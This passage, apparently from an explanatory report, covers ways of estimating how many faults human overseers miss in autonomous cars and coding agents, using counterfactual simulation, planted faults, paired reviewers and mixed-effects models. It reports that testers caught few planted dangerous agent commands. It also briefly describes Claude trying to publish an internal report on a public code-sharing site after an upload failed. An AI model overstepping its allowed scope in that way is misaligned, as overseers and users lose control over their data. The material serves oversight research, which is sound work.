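Two of the 29 simulated contacts also happened in reality after the test driver took over, but they would have been worse without the takeover. Five of the eight most severe events were simulated, so a count of only real collisions would have missed most of them. A count of all disengagements would have consisted almost entirely of takeovers that prevented no contact.

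The simulator has to be very accurate because simulated contacts are so rare. If the 29 simulated contacts made up less than 0.1% of disengagements, there were more than 29,000 disengagements. If the simulator wrongly cleared one in a thousand of them, it would miss at least 29 contacts, as many as it found.

Several assumptions could cause such errors. Waymo's models gave each road user a single reaction to a given situation, but real people vary. In 1,000 takeovers where an attentive driver behind would have stopped in time and a distracted one would not, we should expect 50 collisions if one driver in 20 is distracted, but a model of an attentive driver predicts none. Schwall and colleagues suggest giving each takeover a probability of collision instead of a yes or no. Their simulations also left out any second collision after the first impact. Other assumptions can add collisions. In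 the simulated head-on crash, a car travelling the wrong way hit the stationary Waymo car at 29 mph. The simulation assumed the other driver would not react at all, because that driver's behaviour suggested impairment or fatigue.

### What has supplemented the 2020 method

Waymo now has much more direct evidence. The 2020 data included only 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had analysed more than 270 million such miles in five metropolitan areas and found 82% fewer crashes causing injury and 95% fewer causing serious injury than its benchmark for human drivers. No test driver was there to intervene, so the crash counts don't depend on estimates of how many crashes a driver prevented.

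New software needs approval before it has its own crash record. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out Waymo's twelve criteria for approving a release. One of them, the predicted collision rate, is based on observed collisions and simulated outcomes of past events. Waymo then checks the predictions against data collected after the release.

Other criteria cover faults that a collision simulator would miss. One covers cars that stop improperly, drive too slowly or get stranded, and another covers traffic rules. In the Munich test, 11 of the 24 interventions left after removing false positives were for a stuck van or a misread red light. A simulator that counted only collisions could have classified all 11 as unnecessary.

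*World models* are a newer kind of simulator that generates video of how a scene might continue. Some developers say they can replay a recorded drive with a different action. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, Vista and DrivingWorld. They built 186 cases in a conventional driving simulator, where they could run the same scene twice with different actions. In a typical case, a car emerges from a side street, and the model has to predict what the camera would have recorded if the test vehicle had accelerated.

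A score of 1 meant the generated video matched the correct one, and a score of 0 meant it matched a version in which the other car never appeared. When the models received only the preceding second and a half and the new action, they scored between 0.24 and 0.38 overall. Their videos were convincing but often left out the other car, because nothing in the input showed it was coming. When Zhang and colleagues also gave the models evidence from what actually happened next, the scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70.

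An analyst who replayed a takeover using only footage from before it could make the same mistake. If the driver braked just before a car pulled out, the replay might omit that car and the takeover would look needless. Waymo's 2020 method is less prone to this error because it starts from the recorded paths of the other vehicles. Zhang and colleagues tested only one second of driving in which the other vehicles followed fixed scripts, so their results don't show how well the models predict people's reactions.

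### How reviewers' errors affect the count

Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the interventions that answered a fault, and mistakenly confirm 10% of the needless ones. For the earlier systems, the counts per 1,000 decisions would be:

| | All interventions | Perfect review | Review with these errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, cautious overseers | 58.5 | 9 | 13.1 |
| System B, cautious overseers | 67.0 | 18 | 21.1 |
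| System B, trusting overseers | 14.9 | 10 | 9.5 |

When A and B have the same cautious overseers, B now appears 1.6 times as bad as A instead of twice as bad. If A's overseers are cautious and B's are trusting, A looks worse than B even after the review. Cautious overseers make many more needless interventions, and reviewers mistakenly judge some of them to be needed, so the adjudicated count still partly reflects the overseers' caution.

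Reviewers usually know what happened after an intervention, and this can distort their judgement. If a driver takes over near a crossing and a child runs out from behind a parked van two seconds later, a reviewer who has watched the whole clip may praise the driver's foresight, although the driver could not have seen the child. The reviewer should judge the driver only on what was visible at the time, but should consider the child when judging the car, because the car would have had to respond to the child if the driver had not taken over. A form with a single question about whether the takeover was "necessary" mixes up these two judgements.

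The footage after a takeover also shows the results of human driving. Wang and Zhou measured *time to collision*, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which it is shrinking, in 2,031 takeovers where the car was still closing in on that vehicle. In 78.5% of cases, the lowest value came in the five seconds after the takeover rather than the five seconds before. A reviewer who grades the clip by its most dangerous moment is therefore often grading a moment when the human was already in control. If a driver takes over early and brakes gently, the clip may be so uneventful that the intervention looks unnecessary.

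Reviewers may also have a stake in whether an intervention was needed. Waymo simulated its own cars with its own models of human behaviour, and the Munich researchers classified failures of their own van. California's new rules also let companies decide which takeovers followed a system failure. This does not prove that the classifications were biased, but outsiders cannot check them without the recordings. In medicine, too, reviewers' criteria affect how many alert overrides appear appropriate.

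### Making the review more reliable

The most useful remedy is for two people to review each intervention independently, without knowing the software version, the overseer's identity or each other's answer. They should measure their agreement before they discuss any case, and a third person can settle disagreements. If a second reviewer had the same error rates as the first, and an intervention counted only when both confirmed it, the cautious overseers' counts would be 7.8 for A and 15.1 for B. Both counts are a little low, but B's is again about twice A's. A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, for instance because they see the same poor camera angle.

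A two-stage review can limit the effect of hindsight. Reviewers first watch the recording up to the takeover and write down whether they would have intervened. They then see the rest of the recording and the system's data, and judge whether there was a fault. If overseers record their reasons at the time, as Porsche's commuters did, reviewers can read them after giving their first answer. Seegert and colleagues recommend such notes, along with short interviews after the drive.

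Reviewers need both video and system data. Wang and Zhou examined 323 takeovers in which the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. In 97 of them, that vehicle was clearly relevant on the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. A reviewer who saw only the signals might have concluded that there was no need to brake.

Numerical measures can help, but they don't replace the judgement. Wang and Zhou also fitted a model of how people brake behind another vehicle, and used it to predict how a human driver would have approached the vehicle ahead. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster than the model predicted. This helps explain why people intervene, but it doesn't show whether they needed to, because a car can brake later than most people would and still stop in time.

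Large companies can't have experts watch everything. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023), a paper from Waymo, describes a way to use less of their time. Software picks out possible events, and reviewers examine random samples of them in stages. Suppose the software finds 1,000 possible events. General reviewers check 500 and pass 100 of them on. Experts check 50 of those and confirm 30. The estimated number of actual events is 1,000 × 100/500 × 30/50, or 120.

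The calculation treats the human labels as perfect, but any stage can wrongly reject a real event, and later stages cannot restore it. If each of three stages wrongly rejected 5% of the real events that reached it, only about 86% would survive. Sending a random sample of rejected events to the experts would help estimate how many real ones had been lost.

Engineers can also test reviewers and simulators on moments when nobody intervened, because the recording shows what the system did next. A reviewer watches the recording up to a chosen point and predicts whether a fault will follow. A simulator starts from that point, and engineers compare its result with what really happened. Reviewers and simulators that do well on ordinary moments may still do badly on the harder ones that make people take over, so the test should include as many near misses as possible.

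When the evidence doesn't settle whether some interventions were needed, the analyst can report the number needed as a range instead of forcing a decision on each case. If reviewers find 20 of 50 interventions needed, 25 needless and 5 unclear, the range is 20 to 25. Two systems whose ranges overlap may not differ in how many interventions they needed.

Even a careful review examines only interventions that took place. The Munich van passed 312 of 316 traffic lights without a disengagement, which Seegert and colleagues report as a success rate of 98.7%. If the van had driven through a red light while the safety driver was looking elsewhere, that light would have counted as a success.

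## Estimating the faults that overseers miss

Suppose a programmer refuses two of a coding agent's commands in a month. The log would look the same whether the agent proposed hardly anything dangerous or the programmer approved dangerous commands without reading them.

A *planted fault*, a known fault that somebody harmlessly inserts into the work to see whether the overseer catches it, can help show whether a month without interventions means that the agent is safe or that the overseer is missing faults. Such a month is good evidence that the agent is safe if the programmer overseeing it catches 18 of 20 planted commands, but hardly any evidence if the programmer catches only 2.

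Airports have tested their screeners, the officers who inspect X-ray images of bags, this way for years. Software adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of some passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them. Real bombs are so rare that an airport has almost no other way to measure how well its screeners would spot one during ordinary work.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

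In 2026, Anthropic tried using planted faults in a coding study, with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor to supervise a coding agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no harm. The vendor recorded each tester's answer.

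Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Users in everyday work refuse about 3% of all commands. If the testers refused harmless commands at about that rate, they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one late in a long session.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. The drop is a fair measure of fatigue if the command appeared at a random point. But only testers who got through many prompts could see the command after the fiftieth prompt, and they may have been the quickest to approve from the start. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how the timing was chosen.

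The setting was also artificial. The testers had none of their own files at stake, which may have made them less careful than real users, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The result was very different in an online game where players approve or refuse an agent's commands. Players caught about two-thirds of the threats in 40,000 plays, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The players were looking for threats, whereas Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task. Catch rates depend heavily on what people think their job is, so neither figure necessarily applies to developers working on their own projects.

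Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the figures when it announced that auto mode, its automated check, would become the default. It reported that auto mode had blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying, before the figures came out, that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer", though she may already have seen the data. But an outside vendor recorded the answers, and the number of refusals doesn't depend on how well auto mode works. The comparison with auto mode is more doubtful, because the test used clearly dangerous commands and Anthropic designed auto mode to block destructive and irreversible ones.

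### From catches to faults

Suppose a team has the same catch rate as the testers, and reviewers confirm that 10 of its interventions stopped real faults. The estimated number of faults is the number of catches divided by the catch rate:

10 / 0.136 ≈ 74.

The team therefore missed about 64 faults. This is the earlier formula for the fault rate with the needless interventions already removed.

With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the catch rate is about 2 percentage points. A catch rate of 15.7% would imply 64 faults, and one of 11.5% would imply 87. If Anthropic had tested only 400 people, the range would be roughly 60 to 95 faults.

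These ranges reflect only the uncertainty in the catch rate, not the effect of chance on a count as small as 10 catches. Even if the catch rate were exactly 13.6%, anything from about 40 to 130 faults could plausibly have led to 10 catches. The setting matters even more, since 10 catches would imply only 15 faults at the catch rate from the online game.

The catch rate also has to reflect the conditions in which the real work happens. Suppose the team runs long sessions, so that 80% of its prompts come after the fiftieth. If people catch 17% of faults before that point and 5% after it, the average weighted by exposure is

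0.2 × 17% + 0.8 × 5% = 7.4%,

and 10 catches imply about 135 faults instead of 74.

When catch rates differ between overseers, they need the same weighting. Suppose one overseer reviews a tenth of the work and catches 90% of planted faults, while another reviews the rest and catches 30%. The plain average of their catch rates is 60%, but the average weighted by share of the work is 36%. If they catch 36 real faults together, the plain average implies that there were 60 faults and the weighted average implies 100. Weighting by share of the work assumes that real faults are equally common in the work each overseer reviews. If one overseer gets the riskier tasks, that person's catch rate should get more weight than their share of the work.

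### Why one planted fault cannot rate a person

Anthropic's 13.6% is the catch rate for the testers as a group. Each tester might have had a 13.6% chance of catching any dangerous command, or 13.6% of testers might catch every such command and the rest none. One planted command per person can't distinguish these possibilities because both predict the same result. A second would, because about 2% of testers would catch both commands in the first case and 13.6% in the second.

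Rating individuals takes many more planted faults. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in measured catch rates that comes from real differences between people rather than from chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to divide staff into two similar groups for a trial of new equipment. Decisions about individuals, such as retraining someone, require at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 images per screener, depending on the period.

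Reliability followed a standard formula. If one planted fault has reliability r, then k of them have reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Working backwards from 0.7 for 100 images gives about 0.02 for a single image. The numbers could differ for programmers or drivers, because they depend on how much people vary and how hard the faults are.

### Whether planted faults are as hard as real ones

Dividing the number of faults caught by the catch rate for planted faults gives an accurate total only if planted faults are as hard to spot as real ones. Airports can check this with covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through security. Buser and colleagues found that screeners caught 79% of the items in 1,184 such tests, which was lower than their catch rate for planted images.

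In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had added the weapon to loose items in a tray and 8% when it had added the weapon to a bag.

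Screeners at that airport caught 88% of planted images. Suppose they caught 79% of real threats, as in the covert tests. Out of 100 real threats, they would catch 79 and miss 21. Dividing 79 by 0.88 gives an estimate of about 90 threats, including 11 missed. The estimated total is only 10% too low, but the estimated number of missed threats is about half the true number.

Planted images can still show which screeners are better at the job. In Buser and colleagues' data, a screener whose catch rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

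Anthropic's planted commands were probably easier to spot than many real faults, because they were clearly dangerous. In one incident the company describes, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. A user might mistake that command for a sensible workaround. If real faults are often like this, users catch less than the measured 13.6% of them, and 10 catches imply more than 74 faults.

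How well overseers correct an error can depend on its direction as well as its size. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10. The correct mark was either 8 or 2, and the teachers had a list showing which answers were right. When the mark was too low, teachers who believed an AI had given it changed it to marks that were 22% further from the correct one than those of teachers who believed a colleague had. When the mark was too high, there was no clear difference. A company that planted only overgenerous marks would therefore learn little about how well teachers correct harsh ones.

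### Two reviewers and the faults neither finds

Planting a fault in a car on a public road could cause a crash. An alternative is to have two people search the same recordings for faults without consulting each other. Suppose the first finds 30 faults, the second finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the faults, then 24 is 60% of the total, which must be 40. In general, the estimate is

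(faults found by the first × faults found by the second) / faults found by both.

The two lists contain 36 different faults, so both reviewers missed about 4 others. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch on one day and counting the marked ones in a second catch.

Someone has to remove any entries that aren't real faults before calculating the estimate. If each reviewer also listed six harmless events that the other didn't, the estimate would rise to 36 × 30 / 18, or 60.

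The estimate is too low when some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose there are 100 faults, and each reviewer catches 90% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones. On average, each finds 50 faults, and they have about 41 in common, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61, because the large overlap on easy faults makes both reviewers look more thorough than they are.

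Anthropic's figures make it possible to test the method on real answers, with the testers as one reviewer and auto mode as the other. Its published counts imply this division of the 1,053 planted commands:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The two-reviewer estimate is 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978, which is only 7% below the true total. But testers and auto mode together caught 943 commands, so the estimate implies that 35 got past both, when the real number was 110. Auto mode blocked 96% of the commands that testers refused and 88% of those they approved, which suggests that some commands were easier for both to catch.

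Reviewers' mistakes also overlap if one sees the other's answer. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, pathologists examined tissue samples with AI help. The slides that both the AI and the pathologist got wrong came from only 6 of the 115 cases, all with awkward features such as damaged or badly angled samples. In 4 of the 6, the pathologists diagnosed the cancers correctly when they worked without the AI, so its wrong answer probably misled them.

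The estimate will instead be too high if one reviewer looks mainly for traffic violations and the other for near-collisions, because they will find few of the same faults.

### Rare faults and long watches

The share of faults that overseers catch depends on the system and how long they watch it. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

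*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not clearly change. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average shift may be exaggerated, and few studies used targets rarer than 1%.

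Like the trusting overseers in the earlier example, people who need stronger evidence make fewer needless interventions but also catch fewer faults. A more reliable system can therefore lower its own overseers' catch rate. Per 1,000 images, the percentages from Wolfe's experiment work out as follows:

| Images with a target | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 465 | 35 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 |

Targets fall by a factor of 50, but catches fall by a factor of 66. If the targets were a system's faults, the drop in catches would overstate the improvement by about a third. Fewer faults would still get through, 3 instead of 35. Missed faults increase only if the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the fault rate falls. If an overseer misses 10% of faults, the miss rate can't rise more than tenfold, so a system with a hundred times fewer faults will always have fewer missed faults. If the faults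 are only halved, more could be missed, because the miss rate could easily rise from 10% to 25%.

Experiments with automated systems show a similar pattern, although they usually don't separate the effect of faults being rare from the effect of people trusting the system. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, 73 people spent 40 minutes monitoring three automated searches that made only two mistakes. When the automation overlooked a target, 34% noticed, while 67% noticed its false alarm. A test that planted only false alarms would therefore have made these people look about twice as good at catching mistakes as they were when the automation missed a target. Planted faults should include silent failures, such as missed targets, in realistic proportions.

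People can also become less watchful when an automated system's reliability is steady. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. They were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

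People may not become vigilant again when a system they trust gets worse. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, told 48 participants, including doctors and final-year medical students, that an AI for classifying heart sounds was 96% accurate. Its accuracy over four rounds of ten recordings was 90%, 60%, 50% and then 0%. In the last round, when it was always wrong, participants still agreed with it about 42% of the time. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned the decline without prompting, and 18 did when asked directly about changes.

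Half of the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer, but this didn't help. In the last round they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. The experiment was short and gave doctors none of the other information they would have about a patient, so it may overstate the problem in clinics. Still, a hospital that relied on doctors to report a failing AI could take a long time to learn of the failure.

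How long an overseer has been watching matters less in some jobs than Anthropic's test might suggest. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, studied 642,035 planted images seen by 1,482 screeners. Catch rates fell during a session, and more steeply when screeners had many bags to inspect. A typical screener's catch rate fell by only about 0.3 percentage points for each standard deviation of additional time, while a screener one standard deviation worse than average had a catch rate about 7 points lower.

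These screeners changed tasks after about 20 minutes and had planted images to find, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one planted command in a whole session. Either difference could help explain why the testers' catch rate dropped so much more, as could the problem of which testers reached the later prompts.

### How many faults to plant

Planting more faults gives a more precise estimate of the catch rate, but it can also change the behaviour being measured. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find the letters T and O among similar shapes. In one experiment, each student saw 150 ordinary displays, 30 of which contained a target, both with and without 50 planted targets mixed in. The planted targets raised the catch rate on the ordinary displays from 68.7% to 74.4%.

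The improvement depended on which letter the researchers planted. The catch rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter in most of the planted displays, but only from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, a rise that chance could explain. In another experiment, the catch rate did not improve for a letter that never appeared in planted displays. If a company always plants the same few dangerous commands, its overseers may therefore learn to catch those while the company remains unaware that they miss others.

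Raising the catch rate doesn't distort the estimate if planting continues, because the measured rate then reflects overseers' everyday work, at least for faults like the planted ones. The estimate will be wrong if the company plants faults for one month and applies that month's catch rate to the rest of the year, when overseers expect fewer faults and catch a smaller share of them.

Airports usually plant threats in 1–4% of bags. For a system with 10 faults per 1,000 decisions, planting one more per 1,000 raises the number of faults by only a tenth. A team that handles 100,000 decisions a month would still see 100 planted faults, enough to measure a catch rate near 50% to within about 10 points. If the system had one real fault per 10,000 decisions, planted faults would be ten times as common as real ones at the same planting rate. The team would then be measuring people who expected to find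 faults.

A company can test whether planting faults changes overseers' behaviour by randomly assigning them different planting rates. If people who get five planted faults per 1,000 decisions catch a larger share of them than people who get one, the planting is affecting them. Their interventions in ordinary work may change too.

Planted faults should replace ordinary items where possible instead of adding to the workload. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking people to review more of an agent's actions can make oversight less safe, because routine requests use up attention needed for dangerous ones. Anthropic changed the text of an existing prompt, so testers had no extra prompts to answer. In real work, the overseer would still need to judge the original command afterwards. Similarly, when an airport screener finds a planted weapon, the software removes it from the image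 and the screener inspects the bag again.

Feedback can make overseers better or worse at catching faults. Becker and colleagues recommend telling people when they have missed a planted fault, because this improved their performance. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who learn that an image contained no planted threat may wrongly assume the bag is safe. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision made people more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because it kept confirming how rare the targets were.

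The planted faults also need to be replaced regularly. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10% of its images every year, but catch rates still rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the images. As more screeners approached a perfect score, it became harder to tell them apart, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

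A high catch rate may reflect caution instead of skill. Latscha and colleagues found that screeners caught slightly more planted threats in a quiet remote room than beside the X-ray machine. They may have searched better there, or been more willing to raise an alarm without impatient passengers nearby. The airport had no usable record of false alarms, so the researchers couldn't tell which. A company can avoid this problem by also planting harmless items that look suspicious and recording how often people reject them.

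## Fitting a model that separates system from overseer

Planting faults and adding second reviewers take time, so many companies have only a log in which each decision has a single overseer. They can still compare systems by fitting a statistical model to this log, if enough overseers have each watched more than one system.

The usual choice is a *mixed-effects logistic model*. It works with the odds of an intervention, p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that the overseer intervenes. On a logarithmic scale, the separate influences on the odds simply add up:

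log-odds of intervening = baseline + system + conditions + overseer effect.

Suppose the baseline is −3.0 for an average overseer watching system A on a dry road. System B adds 0.5, rain adds 0.4, and one particularly cautious overseer adds 1.0.

| Decision | Log-odds | Probability of intervening |
|---|---|---|
| System A, dry road, average overseer | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| System B, dry road, average overseer | −2.5 | 7.6% |
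| System B, rain, average overseer | −2.1 | 10.9% |
| System B, rain, cautious overseer | −1.1 | 25.0% |

Switching from A to B multiplies the odds by about 1.65, assuming the effect is the same for every overseer and in all weather. An analyst can test this assumption.

The model is "mixed" because it has both *fixed effects* and *random effects*. The effects of the system and the conditions are fixed, which means they are ordinary unknown numbers. The effects of the overseers are random, which means the model treats them as draws from a bell curve centred on zero. Fitting the model includes estimating the width of that curve. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* calls mixed models the standard technique for grouped data, such as data from military trials with real operators.

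The overseer term can be much larger than the others. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a simulator study, found that stable differences between drivers made up 52–61% of the variance in the main driving measures, while the experimental conditions made up 2–10%. These were measures of people's own driving, so the shares for takeovers could differ.

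### Overseers with short records

Some overseers will have made thousands of decisions and others only a few. The model handles this by *partial pooling*: it moves each person's estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when the record is short. In the simplest version, the person's own rate gets a weight of

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of decisions and ρ is the between-overseer share. This is the formula that gave the reliability of airport screeners' catch rates.

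For a Boston clinician who overrode 9 of 10 alerts, when the average rate was 45% and ρ was 0.11, the observed rate gets a weight of 0.55, so the clinician's estimated long-run rate is 70% rather than 90%. With 90 overrides in 100 alerts, the weight would be 0.93 and the estimate 87%. A logistic model makes a similar adjustment on the log-odds scale.

### Counts per mile or hour

For takeovers, it's often easier to count events than to divide a drive into decisions. The count version of the model is

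log(expected interventions) = log(miles) + baseline + system + conditions + overseer effect.

The first term makes the expected count double when the miles double. Statisticians usually assume that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a steady rate.

*In-Vehicle Human-Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning* (Hager, Sabry and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Poisson model with a driver effect to interventions by 50 people in a moving simulator. The car automatically followed 10 metres behind another vehicle at 80 km/h. Each person completed six trials, half of them with a display that showed the gap and whether the two vehicles were still linked. Before the vehicle ahead braked, people intervened 1.8 times as often without the display as with it (95% interval 1.33 to 2.45).

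The automation was the same in both conditions, so a new display alone can change an intervention rate. People intervened less often with the display, but once the vehicle ahead braked, they collided with it in 56 of 145 trials with the display and 32 of 148 without. The difference in collisions wasn't significant after Hager and colleagues allowed for trial order, which was associated with the display condition.

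### The same model in educational testing

Examiners have long had to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions and the strictness of the marker. The Rasch model gives the log-odds of a correct answer as the candidate's ability minus the question's difficulty. De Boeck, Bakker and colleagues (2011) show in *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function* that the model is logistic with one random effect per person, so ordinary mixed-model software can fit it.

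The *many-facet* version adds the rater. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it for hate-speech ratings as

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k.

P_k is the probability that the rater chooses category k, such as "strongly agree", and P_(k−1) is the probability of the category just below it. θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is to agree with the question, α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the threshold between the two categories. With only two categories, "intervened" and "did not intervene", this is the logistic model above with its terms renamed. This model gives each rater one severity, whereas the Dawid and Skene model gives each rater separate error rates for harmful and harmless cases.

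Readers need to check how each study defines "severity", because the direction of the scale varies. Sachdeva and Boudol's severe raters flag fewer comments because they need more evidence before calling one hateful, whereas severe raters in studies of quality give lower marks and so reject more.

The model also applies when the overseer is an AI. Among 33 language models, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to be more severe in Sachdeva and Boudol's sense (correlation 0.52). A company that upgrades an automated monitor could therefore see fewer flags even if the monitored system hasn't changed.

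Adjusting for raters can change which system ranks first. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed scores that 15 people gave to news summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI models. T5 had the highest raw average among the AI models. Once the scores were adjusted for raters' severity and use of the scale, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Severe raters had scored one of these two models.

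The new ranking is tentative, however, because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each source, and separate models don't necessarily share a zero point. They also tried a single model with a term for the source, but they could not determine that term's values from the data, probably because each summary had its own quality term and came from only one source. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a manual page for the Rasch program Facets, gives a similar example in which a model has one term for John and another for being male, and John's answers don't show how to split his ability between the two.

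### What links the systems

A log can have the same problem with overseers. Suppose four drivers test two cars, and nobody drives both:

| Takeovers per 1,000 miles | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 20 | |
| Driver 2 | 40 | |
| Driver 3 | | 10 |
| Driver 4 | | 20 |

B's drivers took over half as often as A's. At least three explanations fit these figures perfectly, but they disagree about what driver 2 would do in B:

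| Explanation | Driver 2's takeovers per 1,000 miles in B |
|---|---|
| B needs half as many takeovers as A, and both pairs of drivers are equally cautious | 20 |
| The systems are equal, and drivers 3 and 4 take over half as readily | 40 |
| B needs twice as many takeovers as A, and drivers 3 and 4 take over a quarter as readily | 80 |

If driver 2 now tests B for long enough, the result will favour one of the explanations. A and B can also be linked indirectly through C if some drivers test both A and C and others test both C and B.

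The usual output may not show that the links are missing. According to Winsteps, disconnected data have infinitely many solutions that fit equally well, and the standard errors and fit statistics look normal whichever solution the program reports. Facets checks for this and prints a warning, but general statistical software may not.

Even a good plan can fail to produce links. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* (Linacre, 2013) describes rating projects in which pairs of judges were supposed to change partners at every session but might never do so. Linacre recommends starting the analysis as soon as the first ratings arrive, while there is still time to move people. The people who provide the links also have to intervene sometimes, because a driver who tests both cars and never takes over reveals very little about the difference between them.

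After the data are collected, the analyst can only add an assumption, such as that both groups of overseers are equally cautious on average. This is reasonable if the company assigned them at random. Even then, Linacre warns that such constraints are partly arbitrary and that chance in the assignment favours some of those being rated over others.

Another way to create links is to have everyone judge some of the same material. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, all the raters in a session of a spoken-English test scored six common recordings in addition to their normal work, which was enough to place the raters on one scale. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* favours a large common set that covers the whole range of scores. Safety drivers could watch the same recorded drives and press a button whenever they would take over, though they may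 accept more risk in front of a screen than in a moving car.

### Fixed or random overseer effects

An analyst can also give overseers fixed effects, so that the model estimates a separate, unrestricted term for each person. Only people who watched both systems then contribute to the estimate of the system term. If nobody watched both, the model has no unique solution.

A model with random effects always produces an estimate, because it assumes that everyone's caution comes from the same bell curve regardless of which system they watched. For the four drivers above, the estimate would be that B needs about half as many takeovers as A. This is correct only if the company didn't give B to its more trusting drivers.

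Having a few people who watch both systems doesn't fully remove the danger. Suppose ten people watch only A and ten others watch only B, with 500 decisions each, and that people vary as much as the Boston clinicians did. The company gave B to trusting staff, so B's group intervenes 12 percentage points less often than A's. Two more people watch both systems, with 20 decisions on each, and intervene 8 points more often with B.

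A simple random-effects model weights these two comparisons by their precision. The comparison between different people gets about 68% of the weight, and B is estimated to need 5.6 points fewer interventions. With fixed effects, B is estimated to need 8 points more, but the standard error is about 10.5 points. If the two people had made 500 decisions on each system, the random-effects estimate would be that B needs 6.4 points more, much closer to what they experienced.

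Fixed effects, however, discard the information the other 20 people could provide about the systems, and they give a person who never intervened an estimated effect of minus infinity. With only a few decisions per person, a logistic model with fixed effects also overestimates the difference between systems. One compromise is to keep the random effects and add a term for each overseer's share of work with B, so that the system term again depends mainly on comparisons within the same person.

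### People who react differently to each system

In the basic model, B changes every overseer's log-odds of intervening by the same amount. The analyst can add an *overseer-by-system* term to let the change vary from person to person. Suppose B raises the log-odds by 0.5 on average, and the standard deviation across people is also 0.5. About 16% of overseers would then intervene less often with B.

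Whether the extra term is necessary depends on the data. Hager and colleagues kept it for interventions, because the effect of the display clearly differed between drivers, but not for collisions or reaction times. In the study of automated trucks, drivers differed greatly in how they usually drove but did not clearly differ in how they responded to more trucks.

Differing tastes in driving style are one reason to expect people to react differently to the same car. *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust* surveyed 204 people and found that careful and aggressive drivers both trusted a careful automated car more than an aggressive one, but the gap was smaller among aggressive drivers. In *Driving Aggressively or Conservatively?*, Lee, Dong and colleagues found that people with more trust attempted fewer takeovers. Replacing an aggressive car with a careful one would therefore probably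 reduce takeovers most among careful drivers.

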